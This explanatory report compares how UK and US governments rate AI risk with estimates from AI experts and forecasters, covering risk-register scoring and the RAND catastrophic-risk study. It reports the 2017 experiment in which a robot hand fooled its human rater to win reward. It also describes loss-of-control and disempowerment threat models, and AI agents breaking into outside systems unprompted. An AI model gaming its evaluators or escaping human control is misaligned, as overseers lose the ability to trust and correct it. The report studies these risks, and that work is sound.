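# Why Governments Rank AI Risk Lower Than Experts and Forecasters Do, and How to Judge Who Is Right

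## What a risk register and a forecast each measure

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies it plans for, with scores for how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Emergency planners use registers to decide what to stockpile and which services need back-up power. A probability forecast is a person's estimate of how likely a defined event is to happen before a set date. Researchers have recently used forecasts to study how dangerous artificial intelligence could become. Registers make AI look much less dangerous than these forecasts do.

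The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* covered 89 risks, from pandemics and power cuts to an outbreak of the plant pest *Xylella fastidiosa*. AI had no entry because the government listed it separately, without a score, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem that gradually weakens a country. Yet the median AI expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament defined a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

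Those two facts do not yet show how far British officials and the tournament's experts disagree, because the officials were choosing which emergencies to prepare for, while the experts were estimating the chance of a disaster at any time in the next eight decades.

### How a register scores an emergency

The British register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is classified and covers the most serious risks to the country. Each risk is assigned to a department or agency, which writes a scenario for it and proposes the scores. Specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge them.

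The department scores a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. According to an internal method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario has to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Without this rule, officials might compare a mild flood with a severe cyber attack and conclude that cyber attacks matter more.

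Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, where the threat can change faster. They can draw on data and modelling for a flood, while for an attack they weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's weak points. They place each estimate in one of five likelihood bands.

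Impact has five levels too. Officials score the scenario on seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy, security and the environment, and combine the results. They look mainly at harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The 2025 register gives these bands, with deaths and economic cost as examples of the impact scale:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
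|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each risk gets one score for likelihood and another for impact, which together set its position on a grid called the risk matrix. The 2026 guide puts the pandemic scenario at likelihood 4 and impact 5, near the top corner. Both scales are logarithmic, so a move of one square is a large change. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it.

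Three features of this method matter for AI. First, each likelihood band applies only to the specific scenario assessed. A rating of 5–25% for the pandemic scenario is the chance of that pandemic, and a milder one could be much more likely. Second, the lowest likelihood score has no lower limit and the highest fatality score has no upper limit. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a danger with a one-in-a-million chance both score 1, and a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same fatality score as one that kills ten million. Third, officials drop highly unlikely variations before scoring, so the matrix leaves out a danger that is serious only in its extreme versions if officials judge those versions highly unlikely.

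None of this is a defect in a document meant for emergency planning. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government that runs the register, announced the 2026 edition in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, which describes the register as a planning tool, "not intended to be a prediction of future events". The department's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the NSRA aims to cover a representative set of risks rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many causes share. For example, a hospital that loses power needs generators whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply.

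A missing entry is therefore weak evidence about what officials believe, but it is still some evidence. The government presents the register as its account of the most serious risks facing the country and uses the matrix to compare them. If officials privately believed there was a 5% chance of an AI emergency within five years, they would have trouble explaining why the register included a plant pest but not AI.

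### Acute and chronic risks

The register scores only acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. Chronic risks last appeared in the 2020 edition. The UK government then dropped them from the NSRA, and so from the public register, because it judged that estimating likelihood and impact works less well for systemic problems with no clear beginning. It now covers 26 chronic risks, grouped into seven themes, in a separate *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025. The analysis includes AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

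The two lists are partly connected, because a chronic risk can make an acute one more likely or more severe, as climate change does with floods. The 2026 guide requires departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to the emergencies they score. AI can therefore raise the rating of a cyber attack without having a rating of its own. Whether AI should be handled this way is still an open question in Parliament. In February 2026 a member asked whether the next register would include scenarios of AI loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government keeps its scenarios under review so that they suit emergency preparedness, and that the 2025 register already refers to AI as a chronic risk.

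An earlier answer to a question about climate tipping points, *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025), described acute risks as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". The word "likely" is misleading if taken literally, because the register's lowest likelihood band holds scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance. The two-to-five-year limit still matters, because anything officials expect only later falls outside the period they score, however bad it would be.

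### How a probability forecast works

A forecast in the 2022 tournament had four parts: an event, a deadline, an estimate from each person, and a way of summarising the estimates. The event had to be definite enough for people to agree afterwards whether it had happened, so the organisers specified a share of humanity and a span of years. On AI, they asked for probabilities at three deadlines: 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants wrote down their own estimates, argued over them in teams, and could revise them.

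The organisers then reported the median, the figure with half the answers above it and half below, because a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example from a 2023 survey, which asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A worried minority raised the mean, so an article that quotes only that figure gives a poor idea of what the typical researcher thinks. The median, however, hides that minority altogether.

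Many of the best-known figures on AI lack some of these parts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this remark as evidence of concern inside the industry, which it is. But the estimate is a different kind of figure from the tournament's 12%, because it has no deadline and two people could see the same events and disagree about whether he had been right.

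The British scale and the tournament use "catastrophe" for very different numbers of deaths. On the British scale, deaths reach the catastrophic level at just over 1,000. In the tournament, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people at the present population. These thresholds differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so comparing the two ratings as if "catastrophic" meant the same thing in both is misleading.

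A register entry describes one scenario and leaves out its most extreme versions, while a forecast of global catastrophe covers every route to that extreme outcome, including routes nobody has described. A forecaster can also write down 12% without a dataset or a precedent. This lets people estimate the probability of something that has never happened, but the estimate may rest on very little evidence.

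### Four groups, and no single expert side

Experts and forecasters disagree with each other, so the argument is easier to follow with four groups than with the usual two, governments and "experts and forecasters".

Governments state their views in institutional documents. Officials, ministers and outside reviewers all contribute, and the published text gives one agreed position, so it has no median or visible spread of opinion. Britain publishes scores, while the closest counterparts in the United States, the intelligence agencies' threat assessments, describe dangers in words.

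The 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, which is high compared with ordinary hazards but far from a prediction that either outcome will happen.

AI-safety specialists study how advanced systems might escape human control and how to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects several specialists' public estimates of the probability of "doom", including 46% from Paul Christiano, who has led research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, and more than 95% from the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The same list gives under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, one of the most eminent AI researchers. The figures come second-hand from lists on Wikipedia and from the campaign group PauseAI, and the people quoted do not all mean the same thing by "doom". The estimates show that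 some specialists are very worried, but not what the typical specialist believes, because nobody drew these people as a sample and striking estimates are more likely to be repeated.

Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions about politics and economics that usually look no more than about two years ahead. Few of them have any special knowledge of AI. Their median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.13%, less than a fifth of the AI experts' figure in the same tournament and on the same definition. Christiano's 46% is more than twenty times as high, although he was answering a different question.

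Even if the superforecasters are right and the safety specialists are badly wrong, the official position can still seem odd, because a chance of about 2% that AI kills more than 800 million people is grave by any planner's standard. A reader who trusts the safety specialists has to explain why they disagree with both governments and the people who have the best-documented record of forecasting. The relevance of that record is disputed, since Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that skill on short-range political questions carries over to technical subjects or to events decades away.

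### The order of the work

To judge the gap, a reader first needs to establish who made each estimate, what event it covers, by what date, and under what rules. The reader then needs to convert the figures to a common period and severity before measuring the disagreement, because a band for the next five years and a probability for the rest of the century will differ even when two people agree completely. Converting the figures before checking what they cover leads people to explain a gap that is partly an illusion.

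Four explanations usually come up for whatever gap remains:

- Evidential conservatism: officials want data, intelligence or precedent before they rate a danger, and an AI catastrophe has no precedent.
- Political caution: ministers and officials may worry more than they admit, because a published number could alarm the public, offend an industry they are courting or oblige them to act.
- Short horizons: a register looks two or five years ahead, and most forecasts of AI catastrophe put nearly all of the danger later than that.
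- Classification, in the sense of filing and not of secrecy: a government that puts AI among the chronic risks gives it no score, whatever its officials think of the odds.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different consequences. If short horizons and the way risks are filed account for the gap, governments and forecasters may hardly disagree about AI. If political caution accounts for it, governments are more concerned in private than their published position suggests. Evidential conservatism is harder to judge, because requiring precedent protects planners from fashionable scares but also keeps them from seeing new risks.

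After the explanations, this report covers track records. Governments have rated the risk of pandemics and other emergencies that later happened, and forecasters have predicted AI progress that has since been observed, so readers can check past judgements from both sides. It will be decades before anyone can score the estimates for 2050 and 2100. For those, a reader has to weigh the reasoning behind the numbers and the character of the people giving them, and decide how much a good record on near-term questions should count for distant ones.

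## Reading the United Kingdom's official ratings of AI

The British government assesses AI in three documents. The National Risk Register scores emergencies and covers AI mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse. The *Chronic risks analysis* has an entry on AI but no scores. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AI policy, keeps its own AI risk register. Someone who checks only the National Risk Register could wrongly conclude that officials have never considered an AI disaster. The phrase "on the register" can also mislead, because people may assume that AI has a score when it doesn't.

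### The registers of 2023 and 2025

Readers can look up a risk on the matrix near the front of the register, where each risk appears as a number. The number leads to a summary in Chapter 4 of the scenario that officials scored. AI has no number on the matrix in either the 2023 or the 2025 edition. A word search finds mentions of it in the opening chapters and in other entries, but these are not ratings.

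The UK government's *Foreword* to the 2023 edition mentions AI after the invasion of Ukraine, Covid-19 and climate change, and describes it as a technology that brings opportunities "but also a number of risks". A short section on chronic risks, two pages after the matrix, includes AI and gives disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of the harm it could do. Both are slow harms that would not fit on the matrix.

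The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) kept the same layout, with the chronic risks just after the matrix. By then the government had moved its fuller account of AI into the *Chronic risks analysis*.

### The AI entry in the *Chronic risks analysis*

The entry, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", is on pages 40 to 43. It is in the technology theme, along with entries on cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. The UK government lists 26 chronic risks but has published only 25 assessments because it is still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption.

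Each entry summarises the current position, explores how the problem could develop and what else it would affect, and gives examples of measures against it. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, built the method with the Cabinet Office. Their staff reviewed the literature and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They combined existing government scenarios with workshops on possible futures, then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

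That process produces a set of possible futures without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether officials think a severe AI outcome has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance. The government describes how serious each problem is in words instead of scoring it, and those descriptions are hard to compare with a forecast or even with each other.

The document's workshop advice for businesses and public bodies gives some idea of how the method handles extreme outcomes. Organisers are supposed to begin with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. But the government warns that such workshops often dwell too much on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". It expects the future to be a mixture of good and bad, and suggests a question for steering the group back when discussion heads to either extreme.

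This advice is sensible for a firm planning its next decade, since most firms can do little about a civilisational disaster. But it is poorly suited to examining the chance of such a disaster, because a group that follows it will spend most of its time on moderate outcomes. The advice is for people using the analysis, so it does not prove that officials ran their own workshops the same way, although the advice and the workshops both drew on the same government handbook.

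The government's worked example for these workshops combines AI with cyber threats and skills shortages. In it, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Attacks become more frequent and more serious, and many firms cannot find the extra security staff they need. This is a plausible problem for a company, but it is far less severe than the outcomes forecasters considered in the 2022 tournament.

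Participants in the exercise follow their scenario from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. The *Chronic risks analysis* therefore covers a long enough period to include slow or distant dangers from AI, unlike the register with its two-year and five-year limits. The analysis has no figure for those dangers because of the method its designers chose.

The government describes the analysis as a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029. The July 2025 entry on AI may therefore remain the official account of AI as a chronic risk for up to four years, even though the field changes quickly.

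### The register of July 2026

The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026 with a short guide for new readers. According to the guide, the register has 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. This total is consistent with the previous edition, which had 89 risks, as officials added seven and removed one, a disruption to Russian gas supplies.

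Most of the additions concern computer systems. They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, accidental or other disruption to data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure", meaning a mass IT breakdown. The others are interference in democratic processes, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. This list has eight items, but the government counts seven additions. The Cabinet Office's announcement included the attack on police systems and the guide omits it, so the government may be counting two of the eight together.

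AI has no entry. The 2025 edition had no AI entry either, and none of the risks added since is an AI emergency. Loss of control was not added, although a member of Parliament had asked for it in February. Loss of control is also missing from the guide's list of the most significant risks and from the Cabinet Office's announcement.

The government instead covers AI under other risks. According to the guide, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out. The guide also describes advances in AI as part of the reason the country depends so heavily on vulnerable technology, and it links the digital resilience failure and the two data-infrastructure risks to that dependence.

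In the first case an attacker uses AI as a tool, and in the second AI adds to the damage when something breaks. Neither describes an AI system acting on its own against the wishes of the people running it, so a reader cannot assume that the cyber entries cover loss of control.

The government's other statements from that week are similarly limited. Darren Jones, the chief secretary to the prime minister, described AI as a new way for criminals to attack the country and as a huge opportunity. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published the same day, lists AI's risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, along with cyber attacks and realistic fake videos. These harms are real, and some are already happening, but they are far milder than the scenarios behind the experts' forecasts.

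Even where AI affects a score, nobody outside government can work out by how much, because officials publish a single result for each scenario, which already includes whatever they think AI adds. Sometimes they also average several scenarios together. In the 2023 edition, the matrix position of the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry on gas infrastructure is the average of several scenarios grouped as "cyber attacks on infrastructure". If AI had made attacks on gas networks much more likely and left the others unchanged, the published position would have moved only a little.

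### One rating in full

The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the spread of more sophisticated AI. One of them is a cyber attack on data infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario as a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, which are buildings where many companies keep their servers. The attackers steal customer information, intellectual property or details of how the companies operate. Recovery takes from several days to weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years.

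Officials put the likelihood at 5–25%, a score of 4 out of 5. They rated the impact "moderate", the third of five levels in this edition (minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic). The magazine gives the harm as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

The 5–25% is the chance that the data-centre attack happens at least once in the two-year period that officials use for malicious risks. If the chance is the same each year, a probability of *p* over *n* years means a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*), which for the attack is about 2.5% to 13%. The guide puts the unknown-pathogen pandemic in the same 5–25% band, but officials assess non-malicious risks such as a pandemic over five years, so its yearly chance is only about 1% to 5.6%. The attack's yearly probability is therefore more than twice as high, even though the two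 risks share a row on the matrix.

The progress report makes this unclear by calling the period "the next two to five years". A newcomer could think the window opens in two years, but both periods start now.

It is unclear which period would apply to loss of control. Such an event might begin without a human attacker, which suggests the five-year period for accidents. But AI changes quickly too, which is the argument for the shorter period. The choice would affect the score, since a danger that officials expected in the fourth year would count only under the five-year period.

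The figure of 200 deaths also needs careful interpretation. The magazine's numbers match the upper end of the moderate level in the 2025 edition, so the thresholds for the five impact levels appear unchanged. The likelihood bands have not changed.

The overall level also depends on the most severe consequences across the seven kinds of harm that officials assess. A data theft could be rated "moderate" because of its economic cost, even if it killed very few people. "Up to 200 deaths" is therefore best read as the upper limit of the level, not as an official estimate that 200 people would die. Readers who see a death toll beside a cyber risk in the press should check whether it is a limit or an estimate.

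The attacks on water and police systems have the same two scores, although the scenarios differ a good deal. In the water scenario, attackers take over a company's control systems and install destructive software. People are hurt or killed, and the supply may take several months to recover. In the police scenario, the worst effects last several days, and the damage is mostly to investigations, prosecutions and staff safety. Both can have the same impact score because each impact level covers roughly a fivefold range of deaths and a tenfold range of cost.

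For the digital outage, by contrast, the government published a range. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, which covers three of the five likelihood bands and three of the five impact levels. Officials will evidently publish a rating they are very unsure of, at least for a kind of failure that has already happened. The entry builds on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company disabled computers around the world. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot explain why AI has no score. The lack of a precedent might explain it, as might the decision to classify AI as a chronic risk.

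### How official words translate into numbers

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the official phrase for the data-centre attack's 5–25% probability is "highly unlikely". Most people would probably take that to mean well below 5%. The phrase comes from the probability yardstick, a fixed vocabulary that British intelligence analysts use so that a word means the same thing to the writer and the reader. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for the government's analysts, maintains the yardstick. The table compares its terms with the register's likelihood scores.

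| Yardstick term | Approximate probability | Register scores in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 4 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 5 |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 5 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | 5 |

There are gaps between the ranges, so an analyst whose estimate is 7% has to round it to the nearest term.

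The yardstick has five terms for probabilities above 25%, where the register has a single band. Below 5%, the yardstick has only "remote chance", while the register has three bands. The yardstick therefore suits the questions intelligence analysts usually face, such as whether a rival state will move its troops. It works badly for rare disasters because it describes both a one-in-twenty chance and a one-in-a-million chance as a "remote chance".

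An analyst who agreed with the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey, who gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, would write "remote chance". An analyst who agreed with the tournament's AI experts, who gave a 12% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, would write "highly unlikely". Both phrases sound reassuring, but a British official document that called an AI catastrophe highly unlikely would be consistent with the forecast that critics accuse the government of ignoring.

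The yardstick applies only to formal assessments, and ministers use the same words loosely. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare. On the yardstick, "likely" begins at about 55%. This does not contradict the register's 5–25% for the data-centre attack, because Narayan was talking about a different event and set no deadline. But a table that puts probability words from speeches next to those from assessments could mislead readers.

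### The technology department's AI risk register

The clearest evidence that officials have considered loss of control is Jarvis's written answer to Parliament of 25 February 2026. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and wrote that DSIT has an AI risk register. The register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", from national security and defence to the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

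This rules out the simplest explanation for why the National Risk Register does not mention the possibility, which is that nobody in government had thought of it. It settles little else, because Jarvis did not describe the scenarios or give their likelihood or impact. They could range from a faulty system that takes its operators an afternoon to switch off to something close to what the forecasters fear. He also did not say whether DSIT scores its risks on the same scale as the National Risk Register. Even a published score would be hard to compare unless it used the same scale and covered the same period.

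The government does not appear to have published the DSIT register or any of its scores. Many government risk registers are internal working documents, and the answer to Parliament does not support the idea that ministers are hiding alarming scores or that the scores are too low to be worth printing.

Readers cannot tell from the public register whether the classified National Security Risk Assessment includes an AI scenario. According to the 2026 guide, the government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register or does not list them individually. The guide makes this point about conflict between states, and nothing suggests that AI is one of those areas.

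Other official statements in 2026 went further than the register, though none gave a probability. In a written answer on 5 March, Kanishka Narayan said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts". In October, after AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside computer systems on their own, the government promised to prepare Britain better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. Later in the year, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on research by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, to warn MPs of "a dangerous tipping point", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

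The October promise is closer to what the register covers than anything before it, because a serious incident involving an autonomous system would be an acute risk by the government's own definition. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told ITPro that the plans included no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

An entry for loss of control in a future National Risk Register would be a firmer commitment because a department would have to score the scenario and defend the score.

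## Reading the United States' official assessments of AI

Two public American assessments can be compared with the British ones. The first is a study of global catastrophes that Congress ordered in 2022 and the research organisation RAND carried out for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The second is the Annual Threat Assessment, in which the intelligence agencies tell Congress each year what they think endangers the country. Neither gives a likelihood score for AI. The RAND researchers explained why they would not give one, while the intelligence agencies describe AI only in words.

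### What Congress asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Neither definition sets a number of deaths, so two people could agree that an event had killed 50 million people and still disagree about whether it was a global catastrophe. The 2022 tournament avoided this problem by setting its threshold at the death of 10% of humanity.

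Congress's examples of threats were nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, abrupt climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". It did not name AI. The RAND researchers took the last phrase to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

The Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for the assessment. They must coordinate it with senior officials from across the government, including the White House, the FBI, NASA and the departments of defence, energy and health. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, is not on the list, although the secretary can bring in others. The Director's absence from the list may be one reason the two American assessments have so little in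 common.

The first report to Congress was due by December 2023, and further reports are due every ten years, so the next deadline is December 2033. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, dated 31 October 2024, announced the public version about ten months after the first deadline. A ten-year cycle is reasonable for volcanoes but very slow for AI. The newest language model that the researchers gave as an example in 2024 was GPT-4.

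Congress requires each report to include expert estimates of cumulative risk, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823*. PolicyRisk's summary of the Act gives the period as the next 30 years. CustomsMobile's copy of the statute also requires a forecast, made "both qualitatively and quantitatively", of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years.

But the researchers had some discretion over whether to give an estimate. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) described their task as estimating the likelihood of each threat "where reasonably feasible and credible", and they decided that AI did not meet that condition. A short horizon like the British register's cannot explain the decision, because the assessment covers the 30 years to 2054, slightly beyond the tournament's 2050 deadline.

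### How the researchers judged six hazards

Willis and colleagues worked at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for DHS. They searched and summarised unclassified research on each hazard but did not survey experts themselves. They noted that their results do not necessarily reflect the official opinion or policy of DHS, so the study is weaker evidence of what the government believes than an entry in the National Risk Register would be.

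They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption to economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. Their scale for deaths starts at "millions or fewer" and ends at "billions or more". The top level of the British scale starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster at that level could be in the lowest American category.

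The table compares their findings on AI with those on two other hazards.

| | AI | Large asteroid or comet (about 3 km across) | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions about safety and use | About once every 10 million years | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% |
| Worst consequences | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise society and disempower people | Global devastation and possible human extinction | Hundreds of millions killed directly and billions indirectly; possible human extinction |
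| Quality of evidence | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | Geological record and astronomical observation | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Next ten years | Rising, by an unclear amount | Steady or falling | Rising |

Supervolcanoes are the other hazard with a precise figure. The researchers put the chance of a supereruption at 0.0067% a year, or about one every 15,000 years. They had clear evidence that such eruptions happen, but the geological record is incomplete, and they were less sure of the global effects.

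They judged that global warming of 2°C was likely and would be catastrophic for some places and regions but not globally. They put the probability of warming above 4°C, which could be catastrophic, at less than 1%. The evidence was good for near-term temperatures but weaker for later decades and for tipping points.

They gave no overall probability for pandemics. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. The most significant consequences would be illness and death, followed by economic and social disruption.

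At these rates, the chance over the Act's 30 years is about 0.2% for a supereruption and about 0.0003% for a large asteroid or comet impact. Willis and colleagues could give such figures because geologists and astronomers can count past events, which no one can do for an AI catastrophe.

They also placed the hazards on a chart that looks a little like the British risk matrix. One axis shows how widely the consequences would spread and the other shows the quality of the evidence, but neither shows likelihood. AI appears twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with ours. A reader who expects a British-style matrix could mistake poor evidence for low probability.

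### Five routes from AI to catastrophe

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. They compared it to petrol on a fire because software, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, does not do physical damage directly. AI could add to a catastrophe if someone used it to cause harm, or if it influenced an important system in ways that conflict with what people want.

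Their example of the second problem is a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano (the alignment researcher whose 46% estimate of "doom" appeared earlier) and his colleagues. Christiano's team trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which earned the reward because it looked like a successful grab. The experiment was harmless, but the same kind of failure could be dangerous in a power grid or a weapons system.

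The researchers then traced five routes to a catastrophe:

- **Nuclear war.** They thought an AI system was least likely to set off a weapon by itself. It was much more likely to give a leader false information, such as a warning of an incoming strike, and the leader would retaliate. A leader could also strike first because of misplaced confidence that AI had located all of an enemy's weapons.
- **Pandemics.** AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The researchers cited a 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules. Urbina pointed out that making the molecules would be a further obstacle. His study was about chemicals, so it is only indirect evidence about pandemics.
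- **Environmental damage.** A system told to maximise crop yields might speed up deforestation if nobody had told it that forests matter. In extreme cases, some writers fear that AI could use up resources that civilisation needs.
- **Breakdown of institutions.** In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of faulty software. AI failures could cause larger losses in financial markets, and attacks on AI could disrupt electricity or water supplies. Whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend mostly on how weak and interconnected these systems already were.
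- **Human disempowerment.** A system far more capable than people could take power and resources away from them, and they might be unable to understand or resist what it was doing.

The fifth route is the closest to the loss-of-control scenarios on DSIT's register, and the researchers were most sceptical about it. They found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years", which is the Act's period, and called its likelihood over a period such as 100 years unknowable. They thought it unclear how a loss of control would lead to catastrophe, and described the existing scenarios as thought exercises.

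They were sceptical about more than disempowerment, and wrote that there was inadequate evidence that AI's effects on existing dangers would lead to global catastrophe within the period they studied. Yet they thought AI was about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans were to cause one, a likelihood that "seems high as it is". This is the closest the AI chapter comes to rating a likelihood, but it is hard to use because it does not separate what AI adds from what people would do anyway.

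The researchers' phrase "no compelling evidence" means that they had found too little evidence that a takeover could happen. They had not found evidence that it is impossible, or even very unlikely, so the phrase is not an estimate close to zero. Someone who gave a takeover a 2% chance by the 2050s could agree with their judgement, because a 2% chance does not require compelling evidence, but someone who gave it a 50% chance would have a harder time agreeing.

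### Why the researchers did not give a probability

Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons for not basing their study on probabilities. First, some of the risks are new, very rare or poorly understood, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. They thought structured elicitation, in which researchers question experts systematically to get estimates, would probably fall short for very new risks. They said they would have little confidence in a probability for such risks from any source for the foreseeable future.

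The second reason was that the researchers thought ranking the six hazards by multiplying probability by consequence, as analysts often do with risks, would hide more than it revealed. A rate calculated from old craters is a different sort of figure from a guess about future technology. Instead of ranking the hazards, the researchers described how each catastrophe could unfold and where people could intervene. Planners can use these descriptions to look for weak points without knowing the odds.

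For AI in particular, they used the term "deep uncertainty", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the important factors interact, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. One source of the uncertainty is that AI adds to other dangers, such as nuclear war, which have no credible probabilities of their own. Analysts cannot estimate how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war without first estimating that risk.

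This is a reasonable argument, but the researchers did not apply it consistently. They wrote that the true probability of nuclear war is not knowable, yet they reported that published estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80%. That range is almost useless as a forecast, but it shows how far experts disagree. Forecasters had also published widely differing estimates for AI by 2024, but the researchers' summary of AI includes no such range.

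They knew about at least some of these estimates, since they cited the organisers' report on the 2022 tournament for its definition of extinction as a population below 5,000. They could have reported the tournament's AI figures with a warning that they had little confidence in them, which would arguably have been closer to the "expert estimates" that Congress asked for.

A difference between the two cases may justify their choice. People know roughly what a nuclear war is, and scientists understand the direct effects of the weapons. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe may be imagining quite different events, so a range of their estimates could falsely suggest that they disagree about the same event. However, the tournament's organisers had partly dealt with this problem by defining the outcome by the number of deaths.

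### The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the intelligence agencies' assessment on 18 March (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The agencies had a different job, which was to cover the most direct and serious threats to the country "primarily during the next year" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). That one-year period is shorter than the two years the British register uses for malicious acts.

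The agencies covered AI on pages 12 and 13, in a short chapter on technology that also covers quantum computing. They wrote mostly about competition with other countries, calling China the most capable competitor and saying that it aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They treated the supply of advanced chips as an economic and geopolitical priority. They also described how AI had influenced targeting in recent wars, and how it could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

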